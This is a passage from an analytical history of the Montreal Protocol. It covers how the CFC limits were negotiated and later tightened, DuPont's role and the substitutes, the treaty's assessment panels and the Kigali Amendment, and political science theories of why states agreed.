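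| Developing countries | A ten-year delay for those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year |

The 50 per cent figure came from bargaining. The United States had asked for a cut of up to 95 per cent, and the Community had offered 20. The Geneva draft included the 20 per cent cut and put a further 30 per cent in brackets because governments had not agreed on it. By August the proposal stood at 50 per cent, as a New Zealand newspaper reported in *Protocol expected to help save ozone*. The Würzburg scientists had calculated the effects of 25 and 50 per cent cuts but had not recommended either.

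Other numbers in the treaty did come from scientists. During the Geneva talks, a scientific working group drew up a table of "ozone-depleting potentials", which compare the ozone a kilogram of a chemical would destroy with the amount a kilogram of CFC-11 would destroy. The value was 1.0 for CFC-12, 0.8 for CFC-113 and 10 for one of the halons. The group's values for five CFCs and two halons all appear unchanged in the Protocol's annex.

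The Protocol uses these values as weights and limits the weighted total for each group of chemicals. Suppose a country used 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986. Its weighted total was 100 + (50 × 0.8), or 140. To halve that, it had to reach 70, using whatever mix of the two chemicals was cheapest. Governments and companies therefore had some freedom in how to comply, but it was harder for them to replace one harmful CFC with another.

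The working group called its halon values provisional. Halons were also a late addition to the talks, and in April Tolba still needed permission from UNEP's governing council to discuss them. Doubts about the science may be one reason the treaty only froze their use, though halons were also hard to replace in fire extinguishers.

The remaining terms were meant to attract members and penalise states that stayed out. The US delegation wanted to make it unprofitable for a country to refuse its share of the burden, so the import ban closed the parties' markets to outsiders. Developing countries objected to equal treatment. Argentina's delegate pointed out that industrialised countries were responsible for more than 80 per cent of the pollution, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The ten-year delay carried a risk that the Würzburg group had identified,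 since its forecasts were extremely sensitive to how fast CFC use grew in developing countries. Negotiators accepted that risk in return for wider membership.

### The lawsuit, the costs and the substitutes

Much of the pressure for the treaty came from the United States, in large part because of American law. In November 1984 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the EPA for failing to regulate CFCs as the 1977 amendments required. Lee Thomas, who took over the agency early in 1985, soon agreed to negotiate. In a December 1985 settlement, the EPA accepted a deadline for deciding whether to regulate. Pielke and Betsill report that it also promised to do more research, hold assessment workshops and support the Vienna Convention. One international workshop took place in Virginia, where, according to UNEP's record, Benedick spoke for the US government about the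 need for countries to act together.

The lawsuit was strong because the EPA had accepted in 1980 that CFCs were dangerous, which was all the 1977 law required. It helps explain why the United States returned to the issue, but says much less about why the European Community conceded, since an American court could not make European governments sign a treaty.

The US government also had estimates of costs and benefits. Papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* (2024), a White House file on ozone, include draft EPA testimony to the Senate from May 1987. It put the cost of freezing CFC-11 and CFC-12 at 1986 levels at about $200 million up to 2000, and the cost of a 30 per cent cut at about $700 million. Without controls, the EPA expected 105 million additional skin cancers and 2 million premature deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. It calculated how many of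 these a worldwide agreement would prevent:

| Worldwide policy | Skin cancers prevented | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on CFC production | 92 million | 1.8 million |
| 50 per cent cut | 97 million | 1.9 million |

These figures imply that a freeze would deliver most of the benefit, provided the whole world took part. The draft included a justified warning to treat its numbers with caution. The cost estimates assumed that every company would choose the cheapest way to comply. The benefit estimates depended on the same kind of unvalidated models as the ozone forecasts, so the economic case was not independent of the science.

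The timing limits what this analysis can explain, because the US government had adopted its goal of cuts up to 95 per cent by 28 November 1986, almost six months before the draft testimony. The figures may have helped to defend that goal in the summer of 1987, when some officials in the Reagan administration tried to reverse it. In Benedick's account, however, those officials failed because their claim that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses was ridiculed, and Reagan then personally confirmed the policy.

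Industry changed its position before the formal negotiations began. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, accepted international controls. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, declared its support that year for international limits on the growth of emissions, a much weaker measure than a 50 per cent cut. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that DuPont's declaration broke up a united corporate front.

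Falkner attributes DuPont's shift to growing scientific evidence, but adds that many observers suspected the company of trying to create a market for its substitutes. Dialogue Earth favours the commercial explanation and quotes the head of DuPont's CFC division on the opportunity for "a billion-pound market". He said this in 1988, after the treaty, so it is weak evidence of what the company was thinking in 1986. The large European producers Atochem and ICI were also well placed to develop substitutes, yet Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, so the prospect of new products cannot by itself explain why DuPont moved first. A company that expected regulation at home also had reason to want a treaty that bound its foreign competitors.

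People still disagree about whether substitutes made regulation possible or regulation produced the substitutes. Dialogue Earth argues for the first view. DuPont identified HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine, as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Benedick argues for the second, saying that the Montreal Protocol set targets beyond the best technology then available and made research into solutions profitable. Falkner's spending figures fit both accounts. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, revived the programme in 1986, before the Protocol existed, and then committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

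In early 1987 the EPA convened a panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists, which found that the obstacle to CFC substitutes was the lack of a market for more expensive chemicals, not technical problems. DuPont expected to sell HFC-134a for $2 to $4 a pound, when CFC-12 cost about 70 cents. The panel thought that only worldwide regulation could give companies enough reason to produce the substitutes, which could then be on sale within six years. The chemicals therefore existed before the treaty, though the market for them developed only afterward. Negotiators needed some confidence that substitutes would become available, but did not need finished products before they could agree.

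The 1986 assessment was only one of several causes of the treaty. Without it, the United States would probably still have pushed for one, because the 1977 law, the lawsuit and the aerosol ban all came earlier. But European governments could have kept dismissing the American forecasts as the product of one country's models, and the likely result would have been a later or weaker agreement, perhaps a freeze with a small cut. On this reading, the assessment and the comparison in Würzburg narrowed the disagreement among governments and so sped up a political process that was already under way, although the largest scientific questions stayed open. The political scientist Peter Haas gives the experts themselves a larger role.

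### Signing without an explanation for the ozone hole

The Antarctic ozone hole was the most dramatic evidence of damage, but it played almost no formal part in the negotiations. In 1987 scientists did not know what caused it. Possible causes included chlorine from CFCs and natural changes in air movement over Antarctica. According to Benedick, most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly because it did not fit the models.

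Negotiators left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their case. In draft testimony from May 1987, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, Thomas explained that US decisions so far had assumed that nobody knew enough to blame CFCs for the hole or to draw conclusions for the rest of the world. He added that early results from an Antarctic expedition did seem to implicate chlorine. Pielke and Betsill point out that in December 1987, three months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, the EPA still based its proposed rules on the assumption that the hole was unrelated to CFCs.

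This caution had a political advantage, because the argument for controls would have survived even if the ozone hole had turned out to be natural. Benedick insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, to avoid giving opponents an easy target. Officials may well have worried about the hole more than their documents show, but there is little sign that public fear forced them to act. In a US poll taken around the end of 1987, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, according to Dialogue Earth.

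Whether Montreal supports the science-first claim depends on the meaning of consensus. States accepted binding limits before scientists agreed that CFCs had damaged the ozone layer, so consensus in that sense was not a necessary condition. However, modellers did agree five months before the signing about what would happen under different policies, and this probably helped. That is a weaker kind of consensus, and the modellers themselves warned against relying on it too heavily.

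The negotiators dealt with the remaining uncertainty by planning to revise the treaty. The Würzburg group had advised that the Protocol might need a way to respond promptly to unexpected changes in the atmosphere. The final text required the parties to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. While delegates settled the last compromises in Montreal, scientists were flying instruments through the Antarctic stratosphere, and about two weeks after the signing they announced that they had found high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal loss of ozone yet. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs and halons were responsible. It also found that the ozone layer had thinned over North America and Europe, a thinning that the models behind the Protocol had not predicted.

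## Assessment panels inside the ozone treaty, 1988 to today

NASA set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986, eleven months before states signed the Montreal Protocol. The panel, which blamed CFCs for the Antarctic ozone hole, was therefore not part of the treaty, but its timing gave it unusual influence. Its report in March 1988 gave governments the first good evidence of ozone loss over populated countries, when they already had limits they could tighten and a date in 1990 for reviewing them.

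### The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont

More than 100 scientists took part, including Sherwood Rowland, who had helped to raise the alarm about ozone loss in 1974. Most assessments review published papers, but this group reanalysed nearly all the available measurements from ground stations and satellites, because satellite data seemed to show that the world was losing about 1 per cent of its ozone a year. That figure was too high because a plate in the satellite instruments had degraded and earlier analysts had made wrong assumptions about how fast.

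The ground stations showed a smaller loss that was harder to dismiss. After allowing for the sunspot cycle and other natural changes, the panel found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north, a band that includes most of the United States and Europe, had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent from 1969 to 1986. The winter loss was 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 0.8 to 2.0 per cent in most models. The panel was more cautious about the cause of the northern loss than about the cause in Antarctica, saying that CFCs and other gases might explain all or only part of it.

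DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, and had promised in 1975 to stop if they proved dangerous. In a letter dated 4 March 1988 and quoted by Greenpeace, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators that the evidence did not yet point to a need for dramatic cuts. The panel released its main findings on 15 March. Three weeks after refusing the senators, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*.

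*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) emphasises DuPont's commercial interests. The company had earned little from its main CFCs since the late 1970s and expected better profits from substitutes. This helps explain why DuPont accepted international limits in 1986 and could afford to go further in 1988. But its commercial prospects hardly changed during the three weeks in which it changed its mind, so the panel's report better explains the timing. DuPont also had reason to trust the findings, because one of its atmospheric scientists, M. McFarland, was on the panel.

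The promise gave DuPont a lot of flexibility. The company hoped to phase out most CFCs by the end of the century if it could find non-toxic substitutes. Substitutes for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, and a promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, cited the panel in September 1988 when he said for the first time that countries must go beyond the Protocol. The panel persuaded the largest producer and the US government to support stricter limits, but it did not create the demand for them. Some members of Congress had already called for new negotiations in November 1987.

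### How a finding becomes a limit

Article 6 of the Protocol requires the parties to base their four-yearly reviews on the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. The experts have a year to report before each review, and they work in three panels:

| Panel | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Scientific Assessment Panel | The ozone layer and the gases that affect it |
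| Environmental Effects Assessment Panel | What changes in ultraviolet light do to people, crops and ecosystems |
| Technology and Economic Assessment Panel | What can replace the controlled chemicals, how soon and at what cost |

The panels send their advice straight to the parties without political editing, according to Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*. Governments negotiate the wording of the IPCC's summaries, but under the ozone treaty they negotiate only afterwards, over what to do about the findings.

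The parties to the treaty can respond to an assessment with an amendment or an adjustment. An amendment can add new chemicals to the treaty, and it binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment tightens the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. The parties must first seek consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, as long as that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The 1987 text required the two-thirds to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the largest users.

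An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties. It needs no ratification because states agreed to the procedure when they ratified the Protocol. A government that loses the vote must still comply or leave the treaty. A parliament that ratified the Protocol in 1988 therefore accepted both a 50 per cent cut and a way for other states to make it stricter.

So far no government has lost such a vote. In July 2026 the parties disagreed over a committee's membership. The treaty's executive secretary hoped to avoid a vote because it would have been the first in the Protocol's history, according to the *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a daily record of UN environmental talks. The parties settled the matter by acclamation. The possibility of losing a vote may still have made reluctant governments more willing to compromise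 on adjustments, though consensus decisions leave little evidence of this.

### From a 50 per cent cut to a ban

The parties tightened the CFC limits in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. Suppose a developed country used 100 tonnes of the five original CFCs in 1986, weighted by how much ozone they destroy. Leaving aside small exemptions, each agreement would have allowed it these amounts, in tonnes:

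| Agreement | 1995 | 1997 | 2000 | Total for 1995 to 2000 | Projected chlorine in the stratosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 405 | Keeps rising, but more slowly than without a treaty |
| London, 1990 | 50 | 15 | 0 | 145 | Still rises, but more slowly again |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | Peaks and then falls |

The 1987 limits were too weak because CFCs leave the atmosphere slowly. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, EPA officials said in 1986 that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up. This implies that for every 100 tonnes emitted, natural processes removed about 15. If every country had halved its emissions, 50 tonnes would still have entered the atmosphere for every 15 removed. Removal increases in proportion to the amount in the air, so concentrations would have kept growing until removal also reached 50 tonnes,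 at about 3.3 times (50 ÷ 15) their 1986 level.

The London limits allowed 15 tonnes in 1997 and none from 2000, which would have been enough by the same arithmetic, but developing countries had ten more years to comply and other chemicals also mattered. London added ten more CFCs and two chlorinated solvents, but set no limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), CFC substitutes that still contain some chlorine, or on methyl bromide, a pesticide. Copenhagen added both, and for the first time projections showed a lasting decline in the combined effect of chlorine and bromine.

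The deadlines set in Copenhagen in 1992 are unusually easy to trace. A 1991 assessment found that ozone over the northern middle latitudes had declined faster in the 1980s than its average rate since 1970, by about 2 percentage points more per decade according to NOAA's summary. That October, DuPont cited findings from UNEP and the WMO when it moved its own deadlines up to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). In 1992 the US government announced that it would stop CFC production by the end of 1995. That November, the parties to the treaty met in Copenhagen and banned halons from 1994 and CFCs from 1996.

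The treaty adopted phase-out dates that DuPont, the largest producer, had already accepted. The science explains why governments and DuPont hurried, but not why they chose 1996 rather than 1994 or 1999. To choose the year, they needed to know how quickly factories could change.

### What the technology panel added

Atmospheric chemists could calculate the benefit of an earlier ban, but they could not tell a minister whether a circuit-board factory could clean its products without CFCs. Few officials could judge that either, and the companies that knew had an interest in exaggerating the difficulty.

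The technology panel brought those companies' engineers into the assessment. From 1988, Stephen Andersen, one of its leaders, and others recruited volunteers from business, universities, government agencies and campaign groups. Canan and colleagues describe separate committees for aerosols, foams, refrigeration, solvents, halons, methyl bromide and economics. Each technical committee had one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members reported which uses could switch, to what and by when. Specialists from the same trade could now challenge a manufacturer's claim that no substitute existed.

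In his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson credits this process with much of the treaty's later success. Members also took what they learned back to their own companies, so the panel helped bring about the changes it was assessing. In 1988 experts expected significant changes to take at least a decade, yet the ban in developed countries took effect within eight years.

Andersen helped to run the panel and co-wrote the account by Canan and colleagues, so its praise for the panel is not fully independent. Canan and colleagues also acknowledge a conspicuous failure over methyl bromide. Agricultural interests, with support from governments including the United States, delayed the phase-out and, in Canan and colleagues' view, threatened the treaty's scientific basis. Industry experts were probably most useful where some companies expected to profit from a replacement. Many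 growers had no such prospect and stood to lose a cheap pesticide.

Developing countries also needed money, so in London the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays their extra costs of complying. The technology panel estimates how much the fund needs, but governments decide how much to provide. For 2027 to 2029 the panel estimated $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion. Several donors objected that it had based the estimate on permitted consumption, which was higher than actual consumption. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

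### The Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016, HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. The treaty had contributed to this problem by banning the older chemicals, but it could also be used to address it because it already regulated the same factories and equipment.

HFCs were not on the treaty's list of controlled substances, so the parties had to amend the treaty rather than adjust its limits. After seven years of negotiation, they adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. It requires developed countries to cut HFC production and consumption by 85 per cent from their baselines by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85 per cent in the 2040s. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali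 Amendment* (2026). By October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment.

The 2022 scientific assessment estimated that the Kigali Amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The ozone treaty's technology panel and the IPCC had published a joint report on HFCs in 2005, eleven years before governments adopted the amendment. Expert panels, a working treaty and a fund did not lead governments to agree quickly on regulating a new group of chemicals, but they did give governments an existing regime to extend.

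### Unreported emissions

The limits apply to production and consumption, which states report themselves. Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check, and in 2018 they exposed a serious violation. By 2010 the Protocol had banned CFC-11 worldwide for almost all uses, and reported production was close to zero. Yet in May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about 25 per cent, or 13,000 tonnes a year, since 2012. The concentration of CFC-11 was still falling, but more slowly than it should have been. Leaks from old refrigerators and foams could not easily explain a rise that large, so the team concluded that someone was probably making the chemical again.

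The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11. The parties asked the science and technology panels to investigate. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China stepped up inspections, and in 2021 researchers reported that emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

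The production was already illegal, so governments could respond without a new rule. The researchers showed that it was happening and roughly where, which was possible because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind. The rest of the increase was harder to locate because the network covered much of the world too poorly.

That weakness remains. Measured emissions of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, do not match the amounts that states report. In November 2026 the parties asked the scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged states to share emissions data voluntarily. They also discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on arrangements for host countries.

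The treaty's parties can impose consequences on a state once they agree that it has broken its commitments. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other parties, the first such suspension. In that respect the regime acts as an international regulator, though it depends heavily on what its members report.

### Recovery and the remaining gaps

The 2026 scientific assessment is only partly out. The executive summary is available, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The 2022 assessment is therefore still the latest complete one. If current policies continue, it expects ozone to return to its 1980 level at these dates, which the WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) repeats:

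| Region | Expected return to the 1980 level |
|---|---|
| Most of the world | About 2040 |
| Arctic | About 2045 |
| Antarctic | About 2066 |

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and covered 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the greater ozone loss to the weather and says the long-term recovery is still on track. The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica, which changes more steadily than the size of the hole, has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole.

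One threat to the ozone layer's recovery is the Protocol's exemption for feedstocks, which are controlled chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. The 2022 assessment found higher emissions than expected, but a group of delegates who discussed feedstocks in November 2025 failed to agree on a response, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that continuing industrial emissions are now holding back the recovery.

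Nitrous oxide also remains outside the treaty. It destroys ozone and warms the climate, but much of it comes from fertilised soil, which governments cannot regulate as they would a few chemical plants. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed that the panels assess it further, describing it as the last uncontrolled ozone-depleting substance, but withdrew the proposal before the meeting ended.

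## The theory of epistemic communities and its rivals

Political scientists have disagreed since the late 1980s about why governments agreed to limit CFCs. The American political scientist Peter Haas gives experts the largest role, and no theory supporting the science-first claim is more developed than his. Haas tried to explain how a group of experts could change what a government wants, whereas people who propose a scientific panel often assume that governments will act on its findings.

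### How experts come to define a state's interests

Many theories of international politics assume that a government knows what is good for its country. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, argues that on technical problems it often does not. A minister who has never heard of chlorine monoxide cannot tell whether a ban on spray cans would help or harm the country, and so cannot bargain sensibly over one.

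Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, and causal beliefs about what produces a problem and what different policies would do about it. They also agree on how to judge evidence, and they pursue a common policy aim because they think it will make people better off. An epistemic community on CFCs would consist of experts who wanted governments to protect public health before anyone had proved harm, believed that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, accepted laboratory measurements and computer models as evidence, and favoured controls.

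A profession is not in itself an epistemic community. Economists share methods but no single policy aim, whereas a school of economists, such as the Keynesians, can form an epistemic community. Members of a lobby share a policy aim but need not share a view of causes. Haas adds that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, and that a lobby would not. The ozone case was not a hard test of this criterion, because the main anomaly of the 1980s, the hole over Antarctica, suggested that the danger was worse than the models predicted and so gave supporters of controls no reason to withdraw.

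Haas calls the main steps uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. The process often begins with a shock, such as an alarming scientific report, that makes officials notice how little they understand. Their usual procedures stop helping, and politicians can't tell who their allies will be or which policy will keep them in office. They turn to specialists to explain how a physical or social process works and what would follow from each choice. The specialists may tell officials where the national interest lies, or explain the problem so that officials can work it out for themselves. They also rule out options that would not work, which leaves politicians with fewer to choose from.

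Members of the community then gain influence inside ministries and international secretariats, where their views can outlast the original scare. Governments that have accepted those views press others to do the same. Once the new institutions exist, cooperation may continue even if the powerful states that supported it can no longer compel others to cooperate.

Haas qualifies all this heavily. Politicians may consult experts only to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. He thinks experts consulted for these reasons may still impose their own aims. Something similar happened in 1958, when the UN committee on atomic radiation embarrassed the governments that had sponsored it in the hope of keeping a test ban off the agenda. Where experts split into camps, he expects politics to decide. He accepts that the distribution of power among states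 limits how far they follow any network of experts. He claims that experts have influence, but he does not claim that their advice is correct.

### The ozone community

Haas's second paper, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), applies the theory to ozone. It draws on UN and State Department files and on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters.

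UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists 14 people whom Haas counted as members, along with some unnamed EPA officials. Ten worked for American institutions. They included Molina and Rowland, the chemists who first raised the alarm, and Robert Watson of NASA, but also Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, and Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator. Two worked for UNEP, including its director, Mostafa Tolba. The other two were Paul Crutzen, at a research institute in West Germany, and Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey, one of the three scientists who reported the ozone hole.

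If experts gain influence by getting into government, countries where they hold posts should act first and then press others to follow. This is roughly Haas's account. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, he describes the community's methods, which ranged from persuading individuals to the "capture" of decision-making channels. He argues that by winning over the US government and DuPont, the community changed the conditions under which other governments and companies made their decisions. Benedick's appointment is an example of such a channel. According to Benedick, Secretary of State George Shultz and his assistant secretary, John Negroponte, chose him as chief negotiator in 1985. Negroponte is also on Haas's list.

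DuPont's promise in March 1988 to stop making CFCs, soon after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, is some of the best evidence for the theory. The business was worth $600 million, according to a New York Times headline. Mack McFarland, the DuPont scientist on the panel, was the company's principal science adviser on CFCs, so its managers could hear the findings from someone they employed. This is close to the process Haas describes, although it took place in a company rather than a ministry.

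The evidence on the US government is weaker, partly because Thomas and Benedick, who had power over policy, are counted as members of the community. Since people qualified as members partly by wanting controls, saying that the community influenced US policy comes close to saying that officials who wanted controls pursued them. Supporting the theory requires evidence that scientists had persuaded these officials. In Thomas's case, there is also a rival explanation, because an environmental group was already suing the EPA over CFCs when he took charge of it.

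Earlier events fit the theory less well. Sweden, Norway and Canada restricted CFCs in spray cans at about the same time as the United States, although nobody on the list worked in those countries. Reagan's election led the EPA to drop its plans for further controls in 1981, although the experts were still in place and the chemists had not withdrawn their theory.

### Litfin and the framing of facts

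Karen Litfin, a political scientist, tested Haas's theory on the ozone talks and became one of its main critics. Parson (1997), in *International Environmental Negotiations*, reports that her evidence did not support the simple story in which scientists agree first and cooperation follows.

Litfin argues that the science of the 1980s was compatible with different policies. Scientists did not fully agree, and even where they did, nobody could turn their findings into advice without adding assumptions about the economy. For example, according to a footnote in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the projected damage to public health was 90 per cent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent. Over a century, the higher rate multiplies emissions by about 12 and the lower rate by about 3. Chemists could not determine which rate was right, because it depended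 on how many refrigerators, foams and circuit boards people would buy.

In Litfin's account, the crucial change came in 1986, when people began to discuss what would happen if CFC production kept growing for decades. The chemistry was much the same, but the models' forecast of no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions now seemed less reassuring. Litfin credits much of such reframing to "knowledge brokers", fairly junior officials with enough technical training to interpret the science for negotiators. They inevitably served political ends when they chose which results to stress. She also argues that the ozone hole made some interpretations more acceptable than others, even though the negotiators said they were not taking it into account.

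According to Parson's summary of her work, negotiators after 1987 compared policies by their effect on the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere. Experts agreed more about chlorine than about the ozone loss it would cause, so using this measure helped the talks progress without settling the harder scientific question.

Haas and Litfin disagree about where experts get their influence. Haas attributes much of it to their posts in government. Litfin attributes it to their status as experts and their ability to persuade, not to institutional position, according to India Environment Portal's review of her book, *Science backs the politically correct* (1995). These sources of influence are hard to separate in practice, because the unnamed EPA officials on Haas's list may well include some of Litfin's brokers.

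The reception of the 1986 international assessment supports Litfin's account. The European Commission co-sponsored the assessment, yet the European Community kept resisting the cuts that the United States based on the same science. But the comparison of models in Würzburg in April 1987 narrowed the range of forecasts that a government could defend, and the Community changed its offer that month. This is consistent with Litfin's view that the evidence allowed several interpretations but not unlimited ones.

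That flexibility is also a weakness. Parson points out that she offers no specific alternative hypothesis and accepts that her method cannot test one. He also disputes her remark that negotiators who agree on the facts are almost by definition more likely to agree on policy. Disagreement about the facts sometimes helps them agree. A government that doubts the ozone layer will thin may readily promise deep cuts if thinning occurs, because it does not expect to have to make them.

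Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, goes further with the idea of co-production, which is that a society's knowledge of nature and its way of governing itself develop together and shape each other. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, a chapter in a book on the IPCC, uses this idea to bring the wider social and economic order into an account that Haas had centred on experts. The treaty's ozone-depleting potentials are a good example. Scientists drew up the table of values during the negotiations because the negotiators needed a common unit, and the treaty then made the values law. But co-production does not predict which government will move first, or when, so the timing of decisions is not evidence for or against it.

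### Vulnerability, cost and trade

Other scholars think that states knew their interests well enough. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, in *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, predict a country's position from how vulnerable it is to the damage and how much it would have to pay to reduce it (the abatement cost). They use four labels:

| | Low abatement cost | High abatement cost |
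|---|---|---|
| High vulnerability | Pusher | Intermediate |
| Low vulnerability | Bystander | Dragger |

The interest-based explanation predicts that pushers will demand strict rules and draggers will resist them. Positions can change because new technology often makes abatement cheaper, and a country may then accept limits it used to oppose. The explanation has an advantage over Haas's for small countries with no prominent ozone scientists, since it can predict their positions too.

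Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's interest-based explanation accounts less well for two of the countries that mattered most. On these measures the United States was an intermediate and West Germany a dragger, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the talks. The explanation also depends on science more than it may seem to, because until 1974 no government could have known that it was vulnerable to the effects of CFCs. Haas can therefore accept that states follow their interests and still argue that experts told them what those interests were. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta themselves call their explanation partial.

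The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even by acting alone, because the expected benefits were so much larger than the costs. The EPA's draft estimates of May 1987 are consistent with this argument, but they came after the US government had set its goal. They also relied on the ozone models, so this explanation still depends on the scientists' work.

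The economist Scott Barrett focuses on why so many other countries joined the treaty, and stresses its restrictions on trade with non-members. An invented example shows how such restrictions can work. Ten identical countries are considering a treaty. Joining costs a country 5 and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. Every country would rather stay out, because joining costs it more than it gains, even though each would be better off by 5 if all ten joined.

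Now suppose that members and non-members stop trading the goods in question with each other, and that trade with each partner is worth 1. If six others have joined, a country has three trading partners if it stays out and six if it joins. The extra 3 in trade does not cover the net cost of 4. If seven others have joined, it has two partners if it stays out and seven if it joins, and the extra 5 is enough. So once seven countries have joined, every country still outside wants to join, and once an eighth has joined, no member wants to leave.

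The first seven governments need a reason to join other than the trade rule. Barrett's explanation therefore accounts well for the treaty's nearly universal membership, but not for the American proposals of 1986 or their timing. It is also compatible with Haas's theory, since experts may have persuaded the first few governments to join, and the trade rule may have given the rest a reason to follow.

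### Companies and the choice of substitutes

Falkner argues that theories about states and scientists leave out companies' "technological power". Governments never seriously considered running their own programmes to find CFC substitutes, so they had to rely on the chemical industry to learn what was feasible and how soon. Companies that used CFCs mattered too. Makers of spray cans could switch quickly, while refrigeration firms worked closely with CFC producers and tended to accept their substitutes. The treaty's design does not explain why industries responded so differently.

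The choice of substitutes for CFCs is a fairly clean test of whether expert advice was the main influence on regulation, because scientists' warnings conflicted with companies' plans. As early as 1988, scientists warned that HCFC-22, a substitute that still contains chlorine, might soon become unacceptable. Chemical firms expanded production anyway, and the European and North American officials who wanted quick replacements largely ignored the warnings. Governments set no limits on HCFCs until 1992, later than one would expect if expert advice had been the main influence.

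Governments' positions also followed the products of their national companies. DuPont in the United States and Elf Atochem in France were increasing their production of HCFCs and developing HFCs. Britain's ICI added no new HCFC capacity, put its effort into HFCs and tried to convince the British government that an early switch to them was feasible. In the early 1990s European governments other than France pressed for an earlier end to some of the transitional HCFCs than the United States wanted. Europe and the United States had nearly exchanged roles within about five years. Haas's theory gives little reason to expect this, since most of the community he described had worked in American institutions.

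Business power explains much less about how the controls began, because companies had little incentive to develop more expensive substitutes until they expected regulation. Falkner's explanation works best for the years after 1987, when governments had already agreed to act and were arguing about which chemicals to restrict and how fast.

### Why Britain changed its mind

Britain is a good country on which to compare the theories, because it resisted strict controls in 1987 and campaigned for them less than two years later. The notes to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* and Benedick's recollections, which Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, quotes, give most of the dates:

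| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1985 | Farman's team at the British Antarctic Survey reports the ozone hole |
| Early 1987 | American campaigners in Britain prompt television interviews, press articles and parliamentary questions |
| April 1987 | The British government asks the US State Department to restrain the campaigners |
| 1987 | Britain's Stratospheric Ozone Review Group publishes its first report |
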